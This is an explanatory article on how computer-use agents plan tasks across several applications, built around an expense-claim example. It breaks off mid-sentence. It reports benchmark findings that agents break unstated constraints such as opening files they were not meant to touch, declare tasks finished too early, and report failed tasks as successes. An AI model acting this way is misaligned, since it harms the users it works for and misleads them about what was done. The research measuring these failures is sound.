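# How computer-use agents plan tasks that span several applications

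## What a computer-use agent does and why it needs a plan

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software on a computer or phone for a user. The user describes the result they want in everyday language, such as "submit my travel expenses", and the agent does the clicking, typing and file handling. Current agents run on large language models that can read images as well as text.

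The model controls the computer through a program that captures the screen, sends the picture to the model, receives an action in reply (such as a click at certain coordinates), performs it and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide for the company's Claude models, calls this cycle the agent loop. The loop runs until the model's reply contains no further action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Each round is called a step, in which the agent observes the computer and then acts on it.

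Claude can return several actions in one step, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The program should run them in order and stop at the first failure. If it continued after a failed click, the text would go into whatever box had the cursor.

### Three ways of acting

An agent can use the graphical interface as a person does, with mouse and keyboard on the windows it sees. It can operate almost any application this way, but every small operation takes a separate action. The agent can also send text commands to the operating system through the command line, where one command can replace a long run of clicks. Some applications also let other programs call their functions. The agent then sends the function's name and its arguments, such as the title and date of a calendar entry, and the application carries out the operation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format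 for these calls, and the agents in *EE-MCP* (2026) choose at each step between an MCP call and an action on the screen.

*CUA-Master* (2026) puts clicks, shell commands and function calls in one list of permitted actions, so an agent can use them one after another in the same run. After a click, the agent receives a new screenshot, while after a command it receives text consisting of the output, any error messages and a status that shows whether the command ran. The system in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) also returns failed and timed-out commands to the model as observations, so the model can try to diagnose the fault and continue.

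Giving an agent a command line as well as the screen can lower its performance until it learns when to use each. In *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), four existing agents scored 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points lower on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, when they were given a command line. A smaller model's score fell further, from 38.8% to 18.4%. After being trained to use both interfaces, that model scored 53.6% and averaged 14.0 steps per task. With matching training on the screen alone, it scored 50.4% and averaged 22.1 steps. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests a similar choice by adding MCP functions to OSWorld's 369 tasks and measuring whether agents choose sensibly between a function and the screen.

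The boundaries in the list are also less firm than they appear. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to move the mouse and press keys, with loops and conditions where they help, instead of issuing single clicks.

### An expense claim across five applications

In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators, a researcher who attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants to claim the registration, flights and accommodation. The researcher tells the agent roughly where to look. The receipts are in the researcher's e-mail, the charges are on a bank site, the company's rules are open in a word processor, and an earlier expense report holds the personal details. The agent must fill out a new report in the company's portal, attach documents and submit it.

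In one recorded run, an agent took 493 steps across five applications. The table shows some of the points where it obtained or used what the claim required.

| What the claim required | Where the agent worked | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Account code for each type of expense | Company rules, in the word processor | 9 |
| Receipt for the San Diego stay | E-mail | 97 |
| Receipt for the Menlo Park stay | E-mail | 102 |
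| Employee number and cost centre | Earlier report, in the portal | 139 |
| Matching charges for two flights and two stays | Bank site | 249 |
| Three documents to attach | Script in the terminal | 274 |
| Header of the new report | Portal | 290 |
| Submission | Portal | 492 |

The employee number is not in the request or any e-mail, so the agent had to open the old report before it could complete the new one. Other steps have no fixed order, and the agent could have read the bank site before the receipts. Submission has to come last. A new e-mail can also arrive while the agent is working, and the agent must then revise the claim and review its earlier decisions.

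A plan records this kind of structure as the sub-goals the agent intends to reach and the order or dependencies among them. A sub-goal is an intermediate result that takes several steps and can be checked on its own, such as "the amount on every receipt agrees with a bank charge". Without a plan, the agent at step 290 has to use whatever it still has in view to work out again what it has collected and what is missing. The recorded run ended in a submitted report but earned only 0.76 of the available credit. The report had a discrepancy in the location for a daily allowance, and some images were missing from the attachments.

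### The task in formal terms

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, describe such tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on a system whose full condition is hidden. Let $s_i$ be the state of the machine after step $i$: its files, the databases of its applications and its user interface. At each step three things happen:

$$o_i = \Omega(s_{i-1}), \qquad a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid l, o_i, H_{i-1}), \qquad s_i = \mathcal{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i).$$

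The function $\Omega$ turns the hidden state into an observation $o_i$, in this case a screenshot that shows only a small part of the state. The model $\pi$ then picks an action $a_i$ based on the instruction $l$, the new screenshot and the history $H_{i-1}$ of earlier observations and actions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the resulting state. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but their observation also includes the text output of the last command.

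A task is a triple $(l, s_0, \mathcal{C})$: the instruction, the starting state and a set of success criteria. A success criterion is a statement about the state of the machine that must be true for the task, or a sub-goal, to count as done. For the expense claim, one might be that the submitted report carries the correct cost centre. Each criterion $c_j$ is worth 1 if the agent has met it and 0 if not, and has a weight $w_j$, so a run scores

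$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The run succeeds only if $\rho = 1$. Under that rule the recorded expense claim, at 0.76, is a failure.

Hu and colleagues switch off automatic updates and notifications and treat $\mathcal{T}$ as deterministic, so replaying the same actions always leads to the same state. This makes experiments repeatable but leaves out events such as the incoming e-mail, which changes the state without any action by the agent. A fuller model would give $\mathcal{T}$ another input for outside events, and an agent facing such events has to recheck things it has already read.

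The symbol $s_i$ stands for persistent state, the term in this literature for everything the machine retains between steps, such as files, records, settings and sent messages, whether or not it is on the screen. The model's record of the run is separate. OpenAI warns developers in its guide that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a browser session or a login. The machine can also retain things that are missing from the model's record, because many agents keep only recent screenshots to save space. The limit was 20 screenshots in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

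Suppose the agent misreads the Menlo Park receipt. The receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, then a service fee and taxes, then a total of $2,353.99, and the agent records the first figure instead of the total. The receipt was on the screen at step 102, so a 20-screenshot window no longer includes it when the agent begins the new report at step 290. The portal stores the wrong amount, and every later total and attachment that uses it is also wrong. A screenshot of the form wouldn't reveal the error, because it shows a plausible number in the right box. Only a comparison with the receipt or the bank charge would expose it. Such delays are common. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues examined, the median gap between the wrong step and the first clear sign of trouble was 17 steps.

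### How small failure rates add up

Take a task with 20 sub-goals, each of which the agent achieves 97% of the time. If the whole task needs all of them, the chance of success is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

An agent that is nearly perfect on each part of a task therefore fails the whole task almost half the time. The calculation assumes that success or failure on one sub-goal does not change the odds on any other, and that the agent never repairs a failure.

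Checking the result of each sub-goal relaxes that last assumption. If a check catches a share $c$ of the failures, and the agent then tries once more with the same 97% chance of success, the success rate per sub-goal rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)\,c\,p$. A check that catches half the failures raises the success rate for the whole task from 54% to about 73%, and one that catches them all raises it to about 98%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the check raises no false alarms and that the first attempt left nothing to clean up, but even a mediocre check helps considerably. Agents do not reliably check their work unprompted. Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without looking at the result, and OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome as well as the model's final answer.

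The same arithmetic is misleading for single steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% success per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. For 493 steps it would be under 1%. The expense run still got as far as submission because most single-step mistakes are easy to fix. When a click misses its button, the agent can usually see this in the next screenshot and click again.

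*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether independence holds for larger units of work, using chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks that agents carry out by calling functions of simulated web services. It ran 19 models on each subtask alone and then on the chains. For chains of two, the product of the separate success rates matched the actual rate almost exactly. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the actual success rate was 74.4%. Both figures leave out two groups of chains with many tasks that no model passed. One likely reason for the gap is that a model that handles the early parts of a simulated service tends to handle the later ones too. The other is that a chain is graded only on its last subtask and on earlier results that something later depends on, so an agent can skip some intermediate work without penalty. The paper does not separate the two effects,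 so the real departure from independence may be smaller than 33 points.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) reports results from ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. A wrong edit can cause later failures, just as a wrong amount can in the expense claim. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful baseline and not as an established law, and the 54% is best read the same way.

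### From planning programs to separate planners

Planning programs are much older than language models. STRIPS, from 1971, and the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, describe the world as a set of facts and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) describes a plan in this tradition as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method, hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks. Classical planners offer strict guarantees about their results, but *TESS* (2026) notes that experts have to write the description of the domain and the task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) observes that the foundational work also assumed that the planner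 can see the whole world and that each action has one known result. The expense claim fits these conditions poorly because nobody has supplied a formal description of the portal, most of its records are off the screen, and new mail can arrive at any moment.

At first, agents built on language models worked without such descriptions. In ReAct, a method from the early 2020s that *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's reasoning strategies, the model writes a little reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Any plan exists only in the model's running text. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) moved the plan into a separate component, a planner called the Manager. It searched the web and a memory of past tasks, then wrote a queue of subtasks in which each came after those it depended on. Workers carried out the subtasks one by one, signalling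 DONE when they judged a subtask complete. If a worker signalled FAIL, the Manager wrote a new queue based on the machine's current state. Agent S scored 20.58% on OSWorld against 11.21% for the baseline, but it also added memory, web search and a new way of labelling items on the screen, so the gain cannot be credited to the planner alone. *OSWorld 2.0* has since reported 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the original benchmark.

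### The parts of a planning agent

To plan a task, the agent first turns a goal such as "submit a reimbursement claim" into success criteria that it can test against the portal. It then splits the goal into sub-goals, such as collecting the receipts and finding the employee number. To decide how to reach them, it can use maps, which are graphs of an application's screens or lists of its functions. Before starting a sub-goal, the agent checks that the necessary conditions hold, for example that it has the account codes before it opens the form. Afterwards, a verifier, which is a program or model that decides from evidence whether a success criterion is met, checks the result. When the agent revises its plan, or replans, it changes the remaining sub-goals to account for what has happened so far, such as an e-mail that arrived after it began.

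## Turning a request into a goal that can be checked

The researcher's request for an expense claim specifies a result and a few places to look. Before the agent can plan, it has to turn the request into success criteria. It takes the details given in the request, looks up what is missing, and writes the criteria down.

### From the request to a list of criteria

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into a goal, a context and constraints. The goal is the deliverable and its final state, here a submitted report that covers registration, flights and accommodation. The context is the material the work depends on, such as the receipts in the e-mail account. The constraints are what the agent may open, what it must leave alone and what needs approval first. The researcher states some of them by referring to the company's rules. Others are unstated, such as not editing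 the old report while copying the employee number from it, or not moving money while logged in to the bank.

Unstated constraints belong in the list because an agent can break one and still appear to have finished. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks that agents carry out through function calls and commands. They wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing, and collected 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but finished the task in only 13.8% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they finished the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the intended constraints in just 4.7%, and no run did both. This is a harsh test, since the request no longer stated the constraints, but an agent that opens a confidential file does the same harm whether or not the user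 remembered to forbid it.

Next, the agent looks for unstated details in the user's files and history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a detail inferable if the agent can work it out from the user's history, and ask-only if only the user can supply it. The employee number is inferable because the earlier report contains it. Whether Stanford has already paid for part of the second hotel stay might be ask-only.

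With these details in hand, the agent can write the criteria. For the expense claim, the list might look like this:

| Success criterion | Where the expected value comes from |
|---|---|
| The portal holds exactly one new report for this trip, with the status "submitted" | Request |
| The report carries the researcher's employee number and cost centre | Earlier report |
| It has a line for the registration, for each of the two flights and for each of the two stays | Request and receipts |
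| Each line has the account code for its type of expense | Company rules |
| Each amount equals the total on the receipt and agrees with a bank charge | E-mail and bank site |
| Any daily allowance has the right place and dates | Company rules and receipts |
| The report has its three attachments, with every image in place | Company rules and e-mail |
| The earlier report and the bank balance are the same as before the run | Machine's state at the start |

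Each line pairs a claim about the machine with a source for the correct value. A criterion such as "the form is correct" would be useless because it gives a verifier nothing to compare the form with. In the recorded run, the agent made mistakes with the allowance and the attachments, and a list like this would have given it a reason to check both before submitting the report.

### Four ways a request can fall short

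Requests often leave out information the agent needs. Ning and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a table at their usual restaurant tomorrow. Past reservations show which restaurant the user means, but the time and number of guests depend on the occasion. Even "order me lunch", an example from *KnowU-Bench* (2026), doesn't specify the app, diet, budget or payment method.

In other cases, the request could refer to more than one item. In *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an e-mail draft. The notes app has both a "workout plan" and a "workout motivation", and nothing in the request indicates which one the user means.

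Sources can also conflict. In another AppWorld-UL task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the price of the items he listed. He forgot to mention a paper shredder, which the agent could not have worked out from the payment and the list. The expense claim would raise the same problem if the bank charge differed from the $2,353.99 on the Menlo Park receipt.

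Finally, a request may be impossible. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward an announcement to an e-mail address that doesn't exist. The agent should report the error so the user can supply the right address. If it picked a similar address itself, the announcement might go to a stranger. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a procedure that makes an agent examine the logic of the instruction and the evidence on the screen before acting. Across five agents, the procedure raised the average success rate on contradictory and infeasible requests and maintained performance on ordinary tasks.

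### When to ask the user

Suppose the agent has a preferred reading of the request, which is right with probability $q$. Acting on a wrong reading costs $L$, and asking costs $c$. If the agent acts, its expected loss is $(1-q)L$. If it asks and gets a clear answer, it pays $c$ and makes no mistake. It should therefore ask when

$$(1-q)\,L > c.$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure ($q = 0.9$), a mistake would take 30 minutes to repair ($L = 30$), and asking would take 2 minutes of the user's time ($c = 2$). The expected loss from acting is 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is $q = 1 - c/L$, or about 93%, so an agent that is 95% sure should go ahead.

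An agent needs to be much more certain before taking an action that cannot be undone. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes a request to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. If the agent is again 90% sure that the user wants the whole folder gone, but a wrongly deleted note would take ten hours to rewrite, deleting without asking has an expected loss of 60 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for asking. The agent would need to be more than 99.6% sure to justify not asking. If the note could not be replaced, almost no level of confidence would be enough.

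Sometimes the agent can lower $L$ instead of raising $q$. If it saves the expense report as a draft, most mistakes are easy to fix, so it can leave small doubts until just before submission and ask about them in a single question.

*Value of Information* (2026) and related work extend the rule to several possible questions. For each question, the agent in *Value of Information* estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that an agent of this type completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives. One alternative chose the question that would reduce uncertainty most. This can waste the user's time, because an answer may remove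 a lot of uncertainty without changing what the agent should do.

The rule fails most seriously when the estimate of $q$ is bad. If the agent puts $q$ at 0.97 when the true value is 0.8, it calculates an expected loss of 0.9 minutes and goes ahead, though the real expected loss is 6 minutes. An agent that doesn't notice a choice at all behaves as if $q$ were 1. Ning and colleagues found this in failed runs. Asked to book a round trip with no dates given, an agent left the dates that the app had filled in and never treated them as a decision. In other runs the model noticed the gap. The reasoning of Qwen 3.8-27B often included the question of whether to ask, followed by arguments for guessing.

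Agents also respond weakly to $L$. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do across 69 families of system-administration tasks. Signs of greater possible damage had little effect on the agents' behaviour.

The user's answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a choice between two options in which the answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. In the notation used here, its condition for asking becomes $(1-q-\varepsilon)L > c$. With the numbers from the first example and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the benefit falls to 1.5 minutes and asking is no longer worthwhile. The value of $c$ also varies. A fifth question annoys people more than a first, and a two-minute question can delay the work for an afternoon if the user has left the desk.

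### Learning intentions from recorded use

An agent that can predict what the user means needs to ask fewer questions. *IntentCUA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these predictions from recordings of earlier computer use.

The preparation happens before any request arrives. The system cuts the recordings into short units and labels each with its environment, a description and either the action or, for web browsing, the keywords. A neural network then turns the labels of unit $i$ into a vector $z_i$, a list of numbers that stands for its intent. The network learns by minimising

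$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ pulls together the vectors for different labels of the same unit and pushes apart those of different units. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises the network when it cannot predict one label's vector from another's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises it when it cannot recover the original labels from the vector. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. Units with the same purpose should then have similar vectors even if the clicks differed.

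A clustering algorithm groups the units mainly by environment, then divides each group into subgroups by action and description. Within a subgroup, the system rewrites the recorded actions in a common vocabulary. For example, "focus URL bar" and "open web site" are both rewritten as pressing the address bar and then typing an address. The system picks the most typical sequence, removes steps that only corrected a mistake, and replaces specific values, such as a search query or a file path, with blanks. Lee and colleagues call the result a skill hint.

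When a request comes in, the planner converts it into a vector too, narrows the search to the group for the current environment and ranks the subgroups by similarity. What follows depends on its memory of earlier plans:

- If a stored plan matches closely, the planner reuses it and fills in the blanks from the current situation.
- If a stored plan matches in part, the planner keeps it and inserts skill hints where pieces are missing.
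- If no plan matches, the planner fetches two recorded units for each part of the request, and GPT-4o writes the steps from them.

The system stores a new plan only after the user reviews and approves it. This review is a kind of clarifying question, and one review can serve later requests that reuse the plan. The blanks in a stored plan matter just as much, because a plan from last year's conference should carry over the order of the work but not last year's amounts.

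Lee and colleagues tested the system on 286 desktop and web tasks with 30 hours of recordings, which covered only 22 of the 63 domains in the test. They then compared versions with different parts:

| Version | Tasks completed | Planned steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor only | 22.73% | 33.78% |
| With similar recordings, ungrouped | 46.43% | 57.41% |
| With grouped recordings and intent vectors | 54.64% | 77.56% |
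| With grouped recordings, skill hints and plan memory | 53.85% | 81.23% |
| With grouped recordings, intent vectors and plan memory | 62.51% | 85.00% |
| Full system | 74.83% | 91.14% |

Showing the planner any similar recordings at all produces the largest gain, almost 24 points. Removing the intent vectors from the full system lowers the score by 21 points, and removing the skill hints lowers it by 12. According to the abstract, the largest gains on long tasks come from cooperation between the planner and two other components, one that adapts the steps and a critic that checks them. The table can't confirm this because it includes no version without the critic. The right-hand column could also mislead, because an agent can execute every step of a plan based on a misreading of the request.

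### Finding personal details on the machine

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can find personal details for themselves. Its Linux desktop belongs to a fictional user, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*. The desktop has 17 web applications with his accounts already open, and contains 2,398 e-mails, 1,812 bank transactions and 679 calendar events. A trip leaves matching records in the airline, lodging, bank and calendar applications, but the designers planted some contradictions to catch agents that read only one source. The agent receives Scott's name, his e-mail address and a list of the applications, but no profile of his habits. It cannot ask the user questions, so it must find any other details on the machine.

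The 184 tasks follow real requests from users of OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, and 68% of them involve more than one application. In one, Scott wants to know what he usually tips on food delivery, which the agent has to infer from many orders. In another, he wants to send Pam $100, and the agent must first check that she is in his contacts. A model judges each run against 3 to 13 written criteria.

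Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original tests. It met every criterion on 55.4% of tasks, with an average partial score of 81.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 39.1% of tasks and GPT-5.5 29.3%. Opus fully completed 66% of tasks in a single application, but 36% of those in seven or more. It fully completed 82% of tasks that tested inferring habits, though there were only 11 of these.

Jang and colleagues also sorted the failed criteria by cause. Agents declared the task finished too early in 354 cases, never opened a necessary application in 323, and made up a personal fact in only 31. This suggests that agents miss unstated details mainly because they stop looking too soon.

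By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 62.0% on Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), with a limit of 200 steps. The original tests allowed 100 model calls. The leaderboard also lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1%, far above its original result, so small gaps between models on this test mean little.

### How often agents ask

Letting agents question a simulated user can test whether they recognise when they need information that isn't on the device. Ning and colleagues wrote 130 incomplete requests for a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. They gave each agent the user's full history of 3,051 events and access to a simulated user, a language model that answers only what the agent asks. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but fully completed only 47.7% of the tasks, mostly because it made the wrong choices for this user.

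Tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that agents could learn only by asking the user, but agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. Even Opus 5 obtained only about 44% of these details. Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. More history improved their inferences but did not help them notice missing details. Qwen 3.8-27B obtained 33.6% of the details it needed to ask for without any history and 21.2% with all of it.

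AppWorld-UL shows how much the missing answers matter, though its agents call functions and don't operate a screen. Each of its 516 tasks requires the agent to clarify a request, report that something is impossible, seek approval, or do several of these. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% under a rule that also required it to ask every necessary question. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of tasks when Chen and colleagues put the user's answers in its instructions from the start, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in getting the information and using it.

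Tests that check only the final state can hide guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), some tasks require the agent to identify an item from a first-person view of the user's surroundings. The paper reviews 78 successful runs by four models on ambiguous tasks. Three of the models account for 64 of these runs, and in 55 of those 64 the agent picked the right item while at least two readings of the task were still possible. To guard against this, Ning and colleagues chose correct values that differ from the app's default where possible.

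Yuan and colleagues also found in *OSWorld 2.0* that agents guess instead of asking on long desktop tasks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes from people who watched two anonymous agents attempt the same task. The 12 agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, asked too few questions, and voters favoured agents that asked well-chosen ones even when they didn't finish the work. Evidence from real users is valuable because simulated users are too helpful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites a study that replaced the simulated users of an earlier benchmark with 451 people, whose opening requests were less complete.

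### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with details removed, and supplied the missing detail at fixed points in the run. On short tasks with function calls, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the run succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 80% when they had complete instructions. The rate fell to 50% when they learned the goal after 30% of the run and to 39% after 70%, no better than the 40% they reached without any answer.

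Timing made less difference when the agent was missing an input, such as which data source to use. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the answer is useful until about halfway through the run, but at that point the success rate was only 36% with it, against 33% without it. Their coding results contradict the abstract's warning that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Agents that learned of a missing constraint after 90% of the run succeeded 68% of the time, against 56% for those that never did.

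So an agent should settle doubts about the goal before its first step. The 2025 models that Gulati and colleagues observed did not do this. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A simple remedy is to make the agent look for gaps and question the user before it starts. Ning and colleagues tried this with two models:

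| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Ask-only details obtained | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Share of requests that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |
| Questions to the user per task | 0.24 → 1.37 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

Both models completed more tasks, but both also wasted more of the user's time. We can use the ask-or-act rule to compare these effects in minutes. Sonnet 5 asked 1.13 more questions per task, which took 2.3 minutes of the user's time if each question takes 2 minutes. Its failure rate fell by 14.6 percentage points. If a failed task loses the user 30 minutes, that reduction saves 4.4 minutes per task, which is more than the questions take. The two effects balance when a failure loses the user about 15 minutes. For errands that the user could fix in five minutes, the silent version of the agent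 is better, even though it fails more often.

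## Splitting the goal into sub-goals

The success criteria describe the finished expense report but not how to produce it, so the planner has to work out the intermediate results and which ones must come before others.

### From a list to a graph

An ordered list is the simplest form of plan. For the expense claim, the steps might be: read the company rules, collect the receipts from e-mail, open the earlier report, list the bank charges for the trip, match them to the receipts, prepare the attachments, create the new report, fill in its lines, attach the files and submit. The agent starts at the top and only has to remember which step it has reached.

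*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared plans written as a list of sub-goals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative, using 158 web tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a plan. When Qwen 2.5-VL both wrote and executed the plan, it solved 5.1% of the tasks at least once in five runs with a checklist and 2.5% with a list. When GPT-4.1 mini planned and Gemini 2.5 Flash executed, the list did best, at 10.7%. These gaps amount to a few tasks each, and the models are old, so the results don't favour any one format.

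A list also commits the agent to an order that the task may not require. If the bank site is down when the agent reaches the fourth item, nothing in the list shows that it could create the new report in the meantime. A task graph does show this. It is a plan drawn as sub-goals joined by arrows that show which result each one needs, with no cycles. In words, the graph for the expense claim looks like this:

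| Sub-goal | Results it needs | Result it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company rules | None | Account codes, allowance rules |
| Collect the receipts | None | Totals, dates, places, saved receipts |
| Open the earlier report | None | Employee number, cost centre |
| List the bank charges | None | Amount and date of each charge |
| Match receipts to charges | Receipts, bank charges | Confirmed amounts |
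| Prepare the attachments | Company rules, saved receipts | Three files |
| Create the new report | Employee number, cost centre | Draft with a header |
| Fill in the expense lines | Draft, account codes, allowance rules, dates, places, confirmed amounts | Completed lines |
| Attach the files | Draft, three files | Draft with attachments |
| Submit | Completed lines, attachments | Submitted report |

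The ready set contains the unfinished sub-goals whose prerequisites are all complete. If $V$ is the set of all sub-goals, $D$ the set of completed ones and $\mathrm{pre}(v)$ the prerequisites of sub-goal $v$, then

$$R = \{\,v \in V \setminus D : \mathrm{pre}(v) \subseteq D\,\}.$$

At first, the ready set holds the four lookups: the rules, the receipts, the earlier report and the bank charges. Once the agent has the employee number and cost centre, it can also create the new report. Matching must wait for both the receipts and the charges, and submission becomes ready last. Because the graph has no cycles, the ready set is never empty while work remains. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system that starts workers on the sub-goals in this set and edits the graph as results come in.

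The arrows can carry conditions. *UFO3* (2025), which describes a system for coordinating agents on several devices, defines three kinds. An unconditional arrow makes a sub-goal wait only until an earlier one ends, a success-only arrow also requires the earlier one to have succeeded, and a conditional arrow depends on a test during the run. In the expense claim, the arrows leading to submission should be success-only. A conditional arrow could lead from matching to a question for the user, so that the agent asks only if a receipt and a charge disagree.

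### Running sub-goals in parallel

An agent with several workers can carry out everything in the ready set at once. If all ten sub-goals took equally long, the expense claim would need four rounds: the lookups, then matching, attachments and the new report, then the lines and the files, and finally submission. However, filling in the lines and attaching the files both change the same draft, so two workers saving it could overwrite each other's entries. Doing these one after the other brings the total to five rounds for the ten sub-goals.

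Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, measured this saving on 233 tasks. Their planner sends out up to five workers per round, each on its own desktop, and waits until all of them have returned. If worker $k$ takes $s_{r,k}$ steps in round $r$, the degree of parallelism is

$$P = \frac{\sum_r \sum_k s_{r,k}}{\sum_r \max_k s_{r,k}}.$$

The denominator counts only the slowest worker in each round. For the five-round expense claim, $P$ would be 2, and Yu and colleagues measured an average of 2.13. On the 19 tasks that allow no parallel work, the average was 1.09, so the planner mostly avoided splitting those tasks between workers.

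Parallel work saved time but did not make success more likely. On a subset of 51 tasks, going from one worker to five cut the longest chain of steps from 60.5 to 33.3, while success fell from 41.2% to 39.2%, a difference of one task. The system did worst when workers had to fill in one shared document, succeeding on one task in ten. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 also succeeded on only one in ten, so conflicts between workers can't fully explain the low success rate.

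A planner can also leave out a sub-goal. For one shopping task, it told each worker to bookmark the cheapest item in its own shop but assigned no worker to compare the shops. The task would fail even if every worker followed its instructions. Yu and colleagues found that bad splits caused 20 of the 111 failures that the system reported as successes.

### Fairy's three levels

A hierarchy divides the goal by level of detail. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Fairy, a phone assistant with one planner for the whole device, one for work inside an application and one for single actions.

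The device-level planner receives the user's instruction and a list of the installed applications with their functions. It writes an overall plan and chooses the next application task. It also supplies the facts that the task needs from earlier applications and specifies which facts to bring back. A program opens the application, and a language model rewrites the task to include the supplied facts. For example, if the user wants a well-rated restaurant nearby written into a memo, the memo task can then contain the restaurant's name.

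The in-application planner then reads the task and the application's first screen and writes sub-goals. For a burger order, the sub-goals might be to search for a burger, select a meal and confirm the payment. The action planner turns "search for a burger" into four operations: tap the search box, clear it, type "burger" and tap the search button. After each round of actions, the in-application planner compares the new screen with the expected result. It moves to the next sub-goal only if the current one is complete.

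Fairy would need two portal tasks for the expense claim, one to read the earlier report and one to write the new one. The device-level planner could set up both tasks without any information about the portal's menus.

On Sun and colleagues' own test of vague and complex phone tasks, Fairy's completion rate for user requirements was 33.7% higher than that of the best competing agent. The comparison covers whole systems, including Fairy's memory and its questions to the user, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the three levels. Fairy asks its clarifying questions inside the applications, because Sun and colleagues expect vague requests to cause few problems in choosing an application. This design seems doubtful, because a question that first comes up in the third application may come late in the run, when Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal is worth much less.

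### ScopeAct: sub-goals for a cheaper model

Most individual actions don't need a large model. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) examined 14,823 operations by earlier phone agents and found that a program could have listed 82.6% of them in advance from the interface alone. The system therefore uses a large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to plan and a cheaper one, GPT-6 Luna, to select actions.

Sol turns the instruction and the first screen into notes and an ordered list of sub-goals. Each sub-goal has an objective with a visible stopping point, such as the saved expense appearing on the screen. It also includes the exact text for every field Luna will fill in, such as "307.01" for the amount.

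A program then lists the actions available on the current screen, mainly using the accessibility tree, which is Android's description of the screen's buttons and fields for tools such as screen readers. Luna picks one entry at a time and never writes text of its own. It can also answer DONE when it reaches the stopping point, or BREAK when it can't go on. If the program accepts a DONE, Luna starts the next sub-goal without another call to Sol.

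Control returns to Sol when:
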